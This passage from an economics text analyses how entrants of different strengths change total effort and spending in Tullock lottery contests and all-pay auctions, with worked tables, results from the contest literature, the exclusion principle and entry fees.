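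The cost at which a contestant drops out also shifts when someone can change what the prize is worth to its rivals. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* studies a coordinator who does this for its own side. Suppose two allies have unit costs of 1 and 4, and the prize is worth 100 to everyone. An outsider then drops out if its unit cost is 5 or more. Under the paper's solution, the coordinator can make the prize worth 75 to the stronger ally and 150 to the weaker one, without paying out more than 100 on average. The outsider now drops out if its unit cost is 4 or more, because raising the weaker ally's reward adds more effort than cutting the stronger ally's reward removes.

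### How much of the entrant's effort is new

The incumbents' cuts offset part of what D contributes, as the table shows for entrants of different strengths.

| D's unit cost | D's effort | Incumbents' combined cut | Net addition | Part of D's effort offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 51% |
| 1.5 | 9.9 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 54% |
| 1.25 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 56% |
| 1 | 23.7 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 51% |
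| 0.5 | 46.3 | 23.6 | 22.7 | 51% |

Anyone who measured D's contribution by D's own effort would overstate the increase by a factor of about two in every row.

These figures follow from the formula for ordinary-sized entrants. If all m incumbents stay active, summing the formula over them shows that total effort rises by the entrant's effort divided by m − 1 + s, where s is the entrant's share after entry. With three incumbents and a mid-tier entrant whose share is 18 per cent, the divisor is 2.18, so total effort rises by 46 per cent of the entrant's effort.

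The number of active incumbents has the largest effect on how much of an entrant's effort is added to the total. A very small entrant that joins two incumbents adds almost all of its effort, because the stronger incumbent's increase cancels out the weaker one's cut. It adds about half of its effort if it joins three incumbents and about a tenth if it joins eleven. With more incumbents, each has a smaller share on average, and contestants with small shares cut their effort the most in response to a given rise in the total.

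As long as no incumbent drops out, the incumbents' cuts offset a slightly larger share of a stronger entrant's effort. Once C's effort reaches zero, C cannot cut any further. As D's unit cost falls from 1.25 to 1, D adds another 7.3 units of effort while A and B together cut only 2.9, so the share offset shrinks again in the lower rows of the table.

### Several strong entrants

One entrant as strong as A displaces C but leaves B in the contest. Displacing B takes several such entrants. Cornes and Hartley showed in their Theorem 3.3 that enough contestants of the strongest type drive out all the others, and they worked out how many are needed.

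Let c₁ be the unit cost of the strongest type and c₂ that of the next strongest. If n contestants of the strongest type compete only with each other, the total is (n − 1)V/(n × c₁). The next type stays out if this is at least V/c₂. Rearranging gives

n ≥ c₂ / (c₂ − c₁)

A's unit cost is 1 and B's is 1.25, so n is 1.25/0.25, or 5. The next table shows what happens as contestants identical to A join the original three.

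| Contestants with a unit cost of 1 | Total effective effort | Effort of each | B's effort | C's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 61.5 | 23.7 | 14.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 70.6 | 20.8 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 76.2 | 18.1 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 80 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The condition does not depend on the number of weaker contestants, so five contestants like A would keep out a hundred like B just as they would keep out one. The smaller the gap in strength, the more contestants like A it would take to drive B out: 21 if B's unit cost were 1.05, and 101 if it were 1.01. The theorem also relies on constant unit costs.

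A single much stronger entrant can have the same effect as a group of equals. If D alone, with a unit cost of 0.25, joined the original three, total effort would again be 80, B and C would make no effort, and A would again produce 16 units.

Mid-tier entrants can also displace incumbents, but only those weaker than themselves. A single entrant with a unit cost of 1.5 leaves C with a 4.5 per cent chance of winning, and a second makes C exit. No number of these entrants can displace B, because they would stop competing if total effort reached 66.7, while B would stay in until it reached 80. Even with an unlimited supply of them, B would produce about 11 units of effort and A about 22.

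## Why total spending can fall when effective effort rises

Entry that raises total effective effort can either lower or raise total spending, so the effect on spending has to be calculated separately. In the running example, a single entrant with a unit cost of 0.25 raises total effective effort from 50 to 80, and four entrants identical to A would do the same. Total spending is 59.4 before entry. It falls to 32 with the single entrant but rises to 80 with the four.

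### Spending and shares

A contestant spends c × y, which equals c × s × Y. For an active contestant, the share function s = 1 − cY/V makes cY equal to V × (1 − s), so

spending by one contestant = V × s × (1 − s)

In equilibrium, any contestant with a 30 per cent chance of winning a prize of 100 spends 21, whatever its unit cost and whoever its rivals are. A contestant with an even chance spends the most, a quarter of the prize. One with an 80 per cent chance spends 16, the same as one with a 20 per cent chance.

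The shares add up to one, so summing over all the contestants gives

total spending = V × (1 − sum of the squared shares)

If you draw a raffle ticket, put it back and draw again, the sum of the squared shares is the chance that both tickets belong to the same person. This sum is also the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of market concentration. The more one contestant dominates, the larger the sum and the less the contestants spend in total.

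Before D enters, the shares of A, B and C are 50, 37.5 and 12.5 per cent. Their squares add up to 0.406, so total spending is 59.4. The remaining 40.6 of the prize is the three contestants' combined expected payoff. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) measures rent dissipation as total cost divided by the value of the prize. Dissipation is 59.4 per cent by that measure.

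Total spending depends on the contestants' relative strength, not their absolute strength. If better tools halved all three unit costs, the shares would stay the same, total effective effort would double to 100, and spending would still be 59.4.

### Why even contests cost more

Cornes and Hartley rewrote the spending formula to separate the number of active contestants, m, from the differences between them:

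total spending / V = (m − 1)/m − sum of (1/m − s)²

The last term sums the squared gaps between each active contestant's share and an equal share. It is never negative, so spending cannot exceed (m − 1)/m of the prize, and spending reaches that limit only if the active contestants are identical. For A, B and C the limit is 66.7, and their unequal shares keep spending 7.3 below it.

Two contestants can spend at most half the prize. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, derived a formula for this case, which in terms of unit costs is

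total spending / V = 2 × c₁ × c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)²

Suppose two rivals with unit costs of 1 compete for a prize of 100. If one rival's unit cost falls to 0.5 and then to 0.1, total effective effort rises from 50 to 66.7 and then to 90.9, while total spending falls from 50 to 44.4 and then to 16.5. With a large enough gap between the rivals, spending can be an arbitrarily small share of the prize.

If the weaker rival improves instead, spending rises. When the unit costs are 1 and 2, the two contestants spend a total of 44.4. If the weaker one's unit cost falls to 1, they spend 50. A fall in an active contestant's unit cost always raises total effective effort, but its effect on spending depends on whose cost falls.

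This may help explain a puzzle about lobbying. In a lottery contest, many identical rivals together spend nearly as much as the prize is worth, but real spending often looks much smaller. The economist John Riley named this mismatch the "Tullock paradox". Hillman and Riley (1989) proposed an explanation based on unequal rivals. In their model, contenders who place a low value on a political favour tend to stay out, so few take part and spending stays low relative to the prize.

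However, inequality explains the fall in total spending only when there are few contestants. When there are many of every type, only the strongest type stays active. Cornes and Hartley showed that because these active contestants are all alike, their total spending again nearly equals the value of the prize.

Rising marginal costs reduce spending too. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) shows that N identical contestants whose costs rise as effective effort to the power γ together spend (N − 1)/N of the prize, divided by γ, because steeper costs discourage effort. If costs rise with the square of effective effort, spending is half what it would be with constant unit costs. For unequal contestants with costs of this kind, Cornes and Hartley found that the formula based on squared shares still holds once divided by γ, so total spending is still higher in an even contest than in a lopsided one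 with the same number of contestants.

### Spending by strength of entrant

The next table splits total spending between D and the incumbents.

| D's unit cost | Sum of squared shares | Incumbents' spending | D's spending | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 0.406 | 59.4 | | 59.4 |
| 1.9 | 0.388 | 58.0 | 3.3 | 61.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.343 | 50.8 | 14.9 | 65.7 |
| 1 | 0.349 | 41.4 | 23.7 | 65.1 |
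| 0.5 | 0.488 | 28.1 | 23.1 | 51.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.680 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 32.0 |

(Rounding accounts for the small discrepancy in the row for 1.9.)

Total effective effort rises from each row to the next, but total spending rises and then falls. The mid-tier entrant (unit cost 1.5) leads to slightly more spending than the near-peer (unit cost 1), even though it adds less than half as much effective effort.

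Total spending is lower with the near-peer than with the mid-tier entrant because C leaves the contest when the near-peer joins but stays when the mid-tier entrant does. With four active contestants, the upper limit on spending is 75, and unequal shares keep spending 9.3 below it. With three, the limit is 66.7, and spending is only 1.6 below it because A, B and the near-peer have nearly equal shares.

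The difference between 65.7 and 65.1 is small, and it could be reversed with different incumbents. If all three had a unit cost of 1, for example, an entrant with the same cost would bring total spending to 75, while one with a unit cost of 1.25 would bring it to only 72.7.

Among entrants that displace nobody, the one that leads to the most spending has a unit cost of

(sum of the incumbents' squared unit costs) / (sum of the incumbents' unit costs)

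provided that an entrant with this unit cost does not itself displace anyone. For A, B and C this is 5.625/4, or about 1.41, and total spending is then 65.9. The expression is never below the incumbents' average unit cost, which is 1.33 here, and it equals the average only if they are identical. The entrant that makes an unequal contest most expensive is therefore somewhat weaker than the average incumbent.

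Total spending changes little as D's unit cost falls from 1.41 to 1, staying between 65.1 and 65.9. As the unit cost falls below 1, spending drops quickly. At a unit cost of about 0.69, D has a 53 per cent chance of winning and total spending is back to 59.4, its level with A, B and C alone. An entrant stronger than this reduces total spending below that level.

When D enters with a unit cost of 0.5, effective effort rises by 45 per cent and total spending falls by 14 per cent. D spends 23.1 to produce 46.3 units of effective effort, while the incumbents cut their spending by 31.3. Much of the effort they withdraw was expensive, at 1.25 per unit for B and 1.75 for C, and D replaces it at 0.5. The average cost of a unit across the whole contest falls from 1.19 to 0.70.

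Higher effective effort with lower total spending benefits a sponsor who wants a drug and would rather companies not waste money on the race, but it reduces sales for anyone who sells laboratory equipment to all the contestants.

### Why a very weak entrant always raises spending

An entrant just inside the participation cutoff raises total spending because its entry lowers the sum of squared shares. Its own share is so small that its square is negligible, while every incumbent's share falls.

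For instance, when D's unit cost is 1.9, its share is 3.4 per cent, which squares to 0.001. The incumbents' squared shares fall by a total of 0.020. With a prize of 100, that fall raises total spending by 2.0, while D's squared share lowers it by 0.1.

The same reasoning gives an exact rule for an entrant of any strength. If an incumbent's share falls from s₀ to s₁, its square falls by (s₀ − s₁) × (s₀ + s₁). The shares that the incumbents lose add up to D's share, which gives

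change in total spending = V × d × (t − d)

where d is D's share and t is the average of s₀ + s₁ over the incumbents, weighted by how much share each one loses. Spending rises if d is smaller than t and falls if it is larger. The rule also covers an incumbent that drops out, since its s₁ is simply zero.

For the mid-tier entrant, d is 0.18 and t is 0.53, so spending rises by 6.3. For the entrant with a unit cost of 0.5, d is 0.64 and t is 0.51, so spending falls by 8.1.

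### Entrants who value the prize more

An entrant can also be strong because it values the prize more. Analyzing total spending requires separating this advantage from higher returns to effort. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013) call a player's returns to effort "strength" and the value it places on the prize "motivation."

If every contestant has a unit cost of 1 and they differ only in how much they value the prize, each unit of effective effort costs one unit of money, so effective effort equals spending. An active entrant always raises total effective effort in a lottery contest, so here it also raises total spending, however strong it is.

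Mealem and Nitzan, in *Contest effort*, give the total for two contestants with values v₁ and v₂:

total effort = total spending = v₁ × v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

When contestants differ only in how much they value the prize, total spending rises with both values. If both value the prize at 100, they spend a total of 50. If one of them values it at 200 instead, they spend 66.7, and at 1,000 they spend 90.9. Total effective effort rose by the same amounts in the earlier example, where one rival's unit cost fell to 0.5 and then to 0.1, but total spending there fell to 16.5.

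Fang's result that excluding the strongest contestant never raises total effort in a lottery contest applies to this setting. Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2012) explain in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests* that competitive pressure in lottery contests comes mainly from having many active contestants.

### One game with two measures of spending

A lower unit cost and a higher prize value produce the same behaviour. Dividing a contestant's payoff by its unit cost, c, does not change its best choice, and the result is the payoff of a contestant with a unit cost of 1 that values the prize at V/c. Each contestant's effective effort, the shares, the participation cutoff and who drops out are therefore the same in both versions.

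Franke and colleagues use this step for all-pay auctions in which the organiser gives some contestants' effort more weight than others'. They turn the weights into differences in value, solve the simpler game, and convert each contestant's effort back into actual spending before adding it up. The lottery contest needs the same conversion because dividing A's payoff by 1 and C's by 1.75 leaves the two payoffs in different units.

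When D's unit cost is 0.5, the running example has the same equilibrium as a contest in which every unit cost is 1 and A values the prize at 100, B at 80, C at 57.1 and D at 200.

| Contestant | Chance of winning | Effective effort | Spending if unit costs differ | Spending if values differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27.3% | 19.8 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| B | 9.1% | 6.6 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| C | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
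| D | 63.6% | 46.3 | 23.1 | 46.3 |
| Total | 100% | 72.7 | 51.2 | 72.7 |

Without D, total spending is 59.4 if unit costs differ and 50 if values differ. D's entry therefore lowers spending when costs differ and raises it when values differ, although each contestant's effective effort is the same in both versions.

So Fang's result holds in contests with unequal unit costs only for effective effort. Suppose A, B, C and D are lobbyists, and the politician they are trying to persuade keeps whatever they spend. If D is strong because each dollar it spends is twice as persuasive as one of A's, shutting D out would raise the amount the politician collects from 51.2 to 59.4. If the contestants were laboratories and a sponsor wanted the most research progress, excluding D would be a mistake because it would reduce effective effort from 72.7 to 50.

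Real contests can mix the two kinds of advantage. Suppose A, B and C keep their original unit costs and value the prize at 100, while D has a unit cost of 1 and values it at 200. D is as strong as before, so total effective effort is again 72.7. But D now spends 46.3 instead of 23.1, and total spending rises to 74.4. An observer who knew only D's ratio of unit cost to prize value could predict everyone's effective effort and chance of winning, but not whether D's entry would lower or raise total spending.

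## How the result changes with the decisiveness of the contest

In the lottery contest, where r is 1, a contestant that makes twice as much effective effort as a rival is twice as likely to win. The same contestant is only 1.4 times as likely to win when r is 0.5, but four times as likely when r is 2 and about a thousand times as likely when r is 10.

When r is not 1, a contestant's chance of winning, p, differs from its share of total effective effort. It is the contestant's y^r divided by the sum of everyone's y^r. The gain from a small extra amount of effort, per unit, becomes

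V × r × p × (1 − p) / y

Setting this equal to c, as in the lottery contest, gives the spending of a contestant that settles on a definite positive effort:

r × V × p × (1 − p)

This is the spending formula for the lottery contest multiplied by r. For the same chances of winning, a contestant spends more when the contest is more decisive. The formula does not show whether the contestant would do better to stay out, as is often the case when r is above 1.

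### Below 1: everyone competes

When r is below 1, small efforts are disproportionately effective. At r = 0.5, a contestant that makes a hundredth of A's effort is a tenth as likely to win as A. The gain per unit of effort grows without limit as effort shrinks towards zero, so a small enough effort is worthwhile at any unit cost. Cornes and Hartley showed that there is still only one equilibrium and that every contestant is active in it. With no participation cutoff, every newcomer competes and no incumbent leaves.

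The next table gives the equilibrium at r = 0.5 for four possible entrants and for A, B and C, whose unit costs are 1, 1.25 and 1.75. The prize is 100.

| D's unit cost | D's chance of winning | C's chance of winning | Total effective effort | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | | 26.9% | 26.5 | 33.0 |
| 10 | 5.6% | 25.2% | 26.0 | 34.6 |
| 2.5 | 16.5% | 22.0% | 26.9 | 36.7 |
| 1 | 28.6% | 18.6% | 32.1 | 37.2 |
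| 0.25 | 50.3% | 12.6% | 66.8 | 33.1 |

In the lottery contest, an entrant with a unit cost of 2.5 stays out, and one with a unit cost of 1 drives C out. In the less decisive contest, the entrant with a cost of 2.5 has a one-in-six chance of winning, and C keeps competing even against the entrant with a cost of 1.

In the row for a unit cost of 10, D's entry lowers total effective effort, contrary to the rule that entry never does. D produces only 0.26 units but has a 5.6 per cent chance of winning, because the rule for awarding the prize gives small efforts a relatively high chance. The incumbents respond to their lost chance of winning rather than to the amount D produces, and together they cut their effort by 0.72 units, which is more than D adds. In the lottery contest, a laggard like D would change nothing.

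Jensen's theorem still holds, but it applies to the sum of the efforts after each has been raised to the power r. That sum rises from 8.8 to 9.2. If y measures research progress, the theorem guarantees only that this sum rises, and progress itself may fall.

Low decisiveness also limits spending. Cornes and Hartley found that n contestants together spend at most r × (n − 1)/n of the prize, and reach that limit only if they are identical. At r = 0.5, they spend less than half the prize, no matter how many join.

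Cornes and Hartley doubt that the first dollar of spending is infinitely productive, as this version of the formula assumes. They suggest replacing x^r, where x is spending, with (x + k)^r − k^r, where k is a positive constant. Each further dollar still adds less than the one before, but the first adds only a finite amount. The participation cutoff then returns, and many identical contestants together again spend nearly the value of the prize. So weak contestants stay in under the original formula because of how it treats efforts close to zero, and luck alone would not keep them in.

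### Between 1 and 2: abrupt exits and several equilibria

Above r = 1, very small efforts are almost useless. At r = 1.5, a contestant that makes a hundredth of A's effort is only a thousandth as likely to win as A. The contestant's expected payoff is zero if it makes no effort, falls at first as its effort increases, and then may rise to a peak. If the peak is above zero, the contestant does best to make the substantial effort that reaches it, and if the peak is below zero, it does best to make no effort.

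The spending formula shows how large an active contestant must be. Its expected payoff is V × p minus r × V × p × (1 − p), which is negative unless

p ≥ (r − 1)/r

An active contestant needs at least a one-in-six chance of winning at r = 1.2, one in three at r = 1.5, and one in two at r = 2. Because the chances add up to one, at most r/(r − 1) contestants can be active, which is six at r = 1.2, three at r = 1.5, and two at r = 2. In the lottery contest, by contrast, an incumbent's effort falls smoothly to zero as the entrant grows stronger.

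Suppose r is 1.5 and two identical incumbents with unit costs of 1 compete for a prize of 100. Each has an even chance of winning and spends 1.5 × 100 × 0.25 = 37.5, for a total of 75. A third identical contestant then enters.

In one equilibrium, the newcomer stays out and total spending remains at 75. If the incumbents each keep spending 37.5, the newcomer's best positive effort is about 26.5 units, which would give it a 22.9 per cent chance of winning but an average loss of 3.6.

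In another equilibrium, all three compete. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning and spends 33.3, so total spending is 100, the full value of the prize. Each contestant has an expected payoff of zero and would do no worse by quitting. All unit costs are 1 here, so total effective effort is also either 75 or 100.

The newcomer is as strong as the incumbents in both cases, so which equilibrium occurs depends on what the three expect of each other, not on the newcomer's strength. In other equilibria, the newcomer competes and one of the incumbents stays out, and total spending is again 75. The model includes no history that would favor the incumbents, so it treats all three alike.

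*The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) explains this ambiguity with two thresholds for the sum of everyone's y^r. A contestant must compete if the sum is below the lower threshold and must stay out if it is above the upper one, which is r times as high. Between the thresholds, either choice may be consistent with the same sum, depending on whether the sum already includes the contestant's own effort.

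In the example, the thresholds are 385 and 577. Without the newcomer, two active contestants produce a sum of 459, which is too high for the newcomer to join. Three contestants produce a sum of 577, which is just low enough for all of them to stay.

#### A weaker entrant in a stronger incumbent's place

The ambiguity can also let a weak contestant keep out a strong one. When A, B and C are the incumbents and r = 1.5, A and B compete and C stays out in the only equilibrium in definite efforts. Total effective effort is 65.6 and total spending is 72.9.

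If D arrives with a unit cost of 1.5, in one equilibrium it stays out and nothing changes. In another, A and D compete and B makes no effort, even though B's unit cost is lower than D's. D has a 35 per cent chance of winning and a small expected profit, while B would lose about 2.5 on average even at its best positive level of effort. Total effective effort is 57.1 and total spending is 68.5, both lower than before D arrived.

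A near-peer with a unit cost of 1 has a more predictable effect. If it stayed out, A and B's efforts would be low enough for it to profit by joining, so it must be active. B leaves, and total effective effort rises to 75. Entrants with unit costs between about 1.01 and 1.59 may stay out or replace B. Those weaker than B lower total effective effort if they replace it.

Cornes and Hartley found that when r/(r − 1) is a whole number, that many contestants of any one type can be the only ones who compete, even if they are the least efficient type present. In the lottery contest, enough strong contestants always drive out the weak, but in this range the strong contestants may all stay out, even if there are many of them.

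As r approaches 1, more contestants can be active at once, but the number may still vary between equilibria. At r = 9/7, with at least four identical contestants, Cornes and Hartley found one equilibrium with three active contestants, where total effort is 86 per cent of the prize, and another with four, where it is 96 per cent.

#### Contests with no settled efforts

A pure equilibrium, in which each contestant chooses one definite effort, may also not exist. With two contestants at r = 1.5, there is none when one's unit cost is more than about 1.59 times the other's. The weaker contestant's chance of winning would be below one in three, so it would leave, but the stronger one would then cut its effort and make it worthwhile for the weaker one to return. There would be no pure equilibrium if A and C were the only contestants, or in the full group if D's unit cost were 0.5.

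He and colleagues let r differ between contestants as well and asked how hard it is to tell whether a pure equilibrium exists. When many contestants have an r between 1 and 2, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. The hard part is finding which contestants are active. Their chances of winning must add up to exactly one, and 40 contestants who could each be active or inactive make over a trillion possible groups. If only a few contestants have an r between 1 and 2, a computer can check all the groups.

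He and colleagues also give a faster method for finding approximate equilibria, in which no contestant could gain more than a small chosen amount by changing its effort. But when there are several equilibria, an observer who finds one still can't tell which of them the contestants will play.

### From 2 upward: contestants randomise

If r is above 2 for every contestant, there is no pure equilibrium. An active contestant would need more than an even chance of winning, which two contestants cannot both have. A lone active contestant could always do better by cutting its effort closer to zero.

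For two equal contestants, the spending formula gives r × V/4 each. At r = 3 and a prize of 100, they would spend 150 in total and lose 25 each on average, so either would rather quit. Baye and colleagues showed in 1994 that they instead play a mixed equilibrium, in which each chooses its effort at random, with fixed probabilities, so that its rival cannot predict it.

In one of their examples, r is 3, the prize is worth 3 dollars and bids must be in whole dollars. Each player bids nothing with probability 1/7, one dollar with probability 3/7 and two dollars with probability 3/7. Against a rival who bids this way, all three bids give an expected payoff of 3/14 of a dollar. The players together bid 2.57 dollars on average, or 86 per cent of the prize. Some pairs of bids add up to more than the prize, but average spending cannot exceed it in equilibrium because a player can avoid a loss by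 bidding nothing.

Finding such an equilibrium for every r and every set of contestants would be difficult, but the all-pay auction offers a shortcut. Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, studied a wide class of contests in which rivals may value the prize differently, and found a mixed equilibrium with the same payoffs as the all-pay auction. Their earlier paper, *All-Pay Auction Equilibria in Contests* (Alcalde and Dahm, 2007), covers Tullock contests with r above 2 and any number of contestants. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, notes that with two contestants the result already holds at r = 2, and that average spending also matches the all-pay auction. Raising r from 2 to 20 in a two-person contest would therefore not change expected spending.

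A contest is close to an all-pay auction when luck plays only a small part in the result. *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* (Ewerhart, 2017) gives conditions under which every equilibrium of such a contest has the same payoffs and total spending as the auction. Outside those conditions, some equilibria might behave differently.

### The two strongest contestants in an all-pay auction

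The all-pay auction is easiest to describe when every unit cost equals 1 and each contestant's strength is represented by the value they put on the prize. Effective effort then equals spending. Let v₁ be the highest value and v₂ the second highest, with all other values lower than v₂.

If one contestant's bid were predictable, a rival could either beat it by a tiny amount or avoid a pointless expense. Both leading contestants therefore randomise. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, set out the equilibrium:

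- The strongest contestant is equally likely to choose any bid between 0 and v₂.
- The second strongest bids nothing with probability 1 − v₂/v₁. The rest of the time, it is equally likely to choose any bid up to v₂.
- Everyone else bids nothing.

If the second-strongest contestant bids x, it beats the strongest with probability x/v₂. It values the prize at v₂, so its expected winnings are x, the same amount it pays. Because it breaks even on average at every bid, it is willing to randomise. A contestant who values the prize less would lose on average with the same bid, even if it only had to beat the strongest.

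The strongest spends v₂/2 on average. The second strongest spends the same amount when it bids, but it bids only a fraction v₂/v₁ of the time, so it spends v₂²/(2v₁) on average. Adding the two gives

expected total spending = v₂ × (v₁ + v₂) / (2v₁)

Under this formula, total effort rises with v₂ because a stronger runner-up makes the contest more intense. It falls with v₁ because a stronger leader discourages the runner-up and gains nothing by bidding above v₂.

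The next table applies it to two pairs of incumbents, who value the prize at 100 and 60 or at 100 and 95.

| Entrant's value | Total with incumbents at 100 and 60 | Total with incumbents at 100 and 95 |
|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 48 | 92.6 |
| 50 | 48 | 92.6 |
| 90 | 85.5 | 92.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 300 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 55 |

An entrant at 50 never bids against the incumbents at 100 and 60. An entrant at 90 displaces the incumbent at 60 and gives the leader a much closer rival, raising total effort from 48 to 85.5. An entrant at 300 also displaces that incumbent, but raises the total only to 66.7 because the incumbent at 100 now bids nothing two thirds of the time.

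When the incumbents have strengths of 100 and 95, they already compete intensely. An entrant with strength 90 stays out, even though it is only slightly weaker than the incumbents. An entrant with strength 300 reduces total effort from 92.6 to 66.7 because it turns a close contest into a lopsided one.

#### Entrants that tie with an incumbent

Baye and colleagues found that when three or more contestants in an all-pay auction share the highest value, there are infinitely many equilibria, but expected total spending equals that value in all of them. Two contestants who each value the prize at 100 already have expected total spending of 100, so a third with the same value adds nothing. In the lottery contest, the same entrant would raise total spending from 50 to 66.7.

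The effect on total spending is less predictable when the entrant ties for the second-highest value of the prize. Suppose an entrant who values the prize at 60 joins incumbents who value it at 100 and 60. Expected total spending stays at 48 if only one of the two weaker contestants competes, but falls to about 46.4 if both compete and use the same strategy.

### When a strong entrant lowers the total

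An entrant stronger than both incumbents replaces the weaker one, and the old leader becomes the runner-up. Let L be the old leader's value and w the entrant's. Total spending after entry is then

L/2 + L²/(2w)

As w grows, the last term vanishes and the total approaches L/2, or 50 in the table. Let q be the ratio of the weaker incumbent's value to the leader's. Before entry, total spending was L × q × (1 + q)/2. An overwhelmingly strong entrant lowers it when this is more than L/2, which means

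q × (1 + q) > 1

A strong enough entrant lowers total effort when q, the weaker incumbent's valuation divided by the stronger's, is above (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. If the incumbents value the prize at 100 and 60, q is 0.60, and even an extremely strong entrant leaves total effort slightly higher than before. If they value it at 100 and 95, q is 0.95, and any entrant that values the prize above about 117 lowers total effort. The more evenly matched the incumbents are, the smaller the advantage an entrant needs to lower total effort.

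If contestants differ in unit cost, the formula gives total effective effort when V/c replaces each value. The two active contestants spend the same amount on average, and together they spend an average of V times the ratio of the stronger contestant's unit cost to the weaker one's. Lowering the stronger contestant's unit cost therefore reduces both effective effort and spending, whereas in the lottery contest it always raises effective effort.

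The equivalent values for A, B and C are 100, 80 and 57.1, so total effective effort in the all-pay auction is 72. The next table compares how much D changes the total at different values of r, using the all-pay equilibrium for r = 2 or more.

| D's unit cost | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +2.4 | +4.5 | 0 or −8.6 | 0 |
| 1 | +5.6 | +11.5 | +9.4 | +28 |
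| 0.25 | +40.3 | +30 | No pure equilibrium | −9.5 |

The mid-tier entrant, with a unit cost of 1.5, adds to the total only in the two less decisive contests. It stays out of the all-pay auction because it cannot displace B. The near-peer raises the total in every column and has its largest effect in the all-pay auction, where A then faces an exact equal. The much stronger entrant has its largest effect at r = 0.5, but it lowers the total in the all-pay auction. D reduces total effective effort in that auction whenever its unit cost is below about 0.44.

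### The exclusion principle

Someone who benefits from spending in a contest may therefore want to keep the strongest contestant out. *Rigging the lobbying process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) reached this conclusion about politicians who collect campaign contributions. The law stops a politician from openly selling a favour to the highest bidder, and refunding the losers would make it obvious that the favour was for sale. So lobbyists pay whether they win or lose, as in an all-pay auction.

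If three lobbyists in an all-pay auction value a favour at 300, 100 and 95, the politician can expect to collect 66.7. Excluding the lobbyist who values it at 300 raises this to 92.6. This effect is called the exclusion principle, and it does not hold in the lottery contest.

Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, objected that the principle depends on always giving the prize to the highest bidder. They proposed that the strongest contestant should win only if its bid exceeds every other bid by a margin announced in advance. Otherwise, the highest of the other bidders would win.

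The margin can be almost as large as v₁ − v₂, the strongest contestant's expected gain under the ordinary rule. The strongest contestant still expects to gain from competing, so it adds the margin to each of its bids. The others bid as before, and everyone's chance of winning stays the same. With values of 300, 100 and 95, a margin just under 200 raises expected revenue from 66.7 to almost 266.7, while excluding the strongest contestant raises it to only 92.6.

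Under this rule, a politician never gains by excluding the strongest contestant but may gain by excluding the second strongest. In the same example, excluding the lobbyist at 100 and keeping the one at 95 allows a margin of almost 205 and raises revenue slightly, to about 267.5. The weaker lobbyist's bids bring in less, but the larger margin adds more than this loss. Gale and Stegeman suggest that organisers may have other reasons to limit the number of contestants, such as the cost of judging many bids.

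The organiser can also take an intermediate approach, reserving part of the prize for the weaker contestants while still letting the strong one compete for the rest. In *Semi-Targeted All-Pay Auctions*, Dahm (2018) found that with one strong contestant and two weaker ones, almost any such split gives more expected total effort than a standard all-pay auction.

These remedies require an organiser who knows which contestants are strong and can change how the prize is awarded. A politician granting a favour may be able to do this. When firms compete for a market that goes to the best product, there may be no one who can require the strongest firm to win by a margin or reserve some customers for its rivals. Gale and Stegeman's objection therefore weakens the case for excluding the strongest contestant, but an overwhelmingly strong entrant can still reduce total effort where the ordinary rule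 applies.

### When contestants do not know each other's strength

The formula for the all-pay auction also assumes that each contestant knows exactly how much the others value the prize. Kirkegaard studied two contestants who each know their own value but only the probability distribution of their rival's. The value of a contestant of strength v can be anywhere from 0 to v.

When values are uncertain and one of two equal contestants becomes slightly stronger, both spend more on average. If values were known, the stronger contestant would spend the same on average and the weaker one would spend less. Kirkegaard found that total spending rises instead of falling however small the uncertainty is, as long as every value in the range remains possible.

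A much larger gap in strength can raise or lower total spending. As one contestant becomes overwhelmingly strong, average total spending approaches half the highest value in the other's range, whatever the probabilities within that range. Suppose both ranges initially run from 0 to 100. If every value is equally likely, the contestants initially spend an average of 33.3 in total, and making one of them overwhelmingly strong raises this to about 50. If almost all the probability is close to 100, they initially spend nearly 100, and the same change cuts the total by almost half.

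## Entry costs and the replacement of marginal contestants

In the contests so far, contestants paid only for their effort. But a research team may need a laboratory before it can make any progress, and a lobbyist may need an office and a licence. Suppose each contestant in a lottery contest must pay a fixed fee, K, to take part. Contestants decide whether to pay, see who else has paid, and then choose their effort.

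The fee does not affect anyone's best level of effort, because contestants have already paid it when they choose their effort. The payoff before the fee for an active contestant with share s is therefore still V × s². A contestant takes part only if this payoff is at least the fee, K, so it needs a share of at least √(K/V). With a prize of 100 and a fee of 1, the minimum share is 10 per cent.

Even this small fee changes how the mid-tier entrant, D, affects A, B and C. If D enters with a unit cost of 1.5 and there is no fee, C stays in with a 4.5 per cent chance of winning. C's expected payoff after the cost of its effort is only 0.2, so it stays out if the fee is 1. A, B and D then produce 53.3 units in total, slightly less than the 54.5 that all four produce without a fee. The fee makes C's exit abrupt, because C leaves when it would otherwise still produce 2.5 units.

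### How marginal contestants set the total

Now suppose there are many potential contestants with the same unit cost, c, and nobody stronger. Each one that joins reduces the others' shares, and they keep joining until a share is worth only the fee. If an indifferent contestant takes part, entry stops when each share has fallen to √(K/V). Putting this into the share function, s = 1 − cY/V, gives

Y = (V/c) × (1 − √(K/V))

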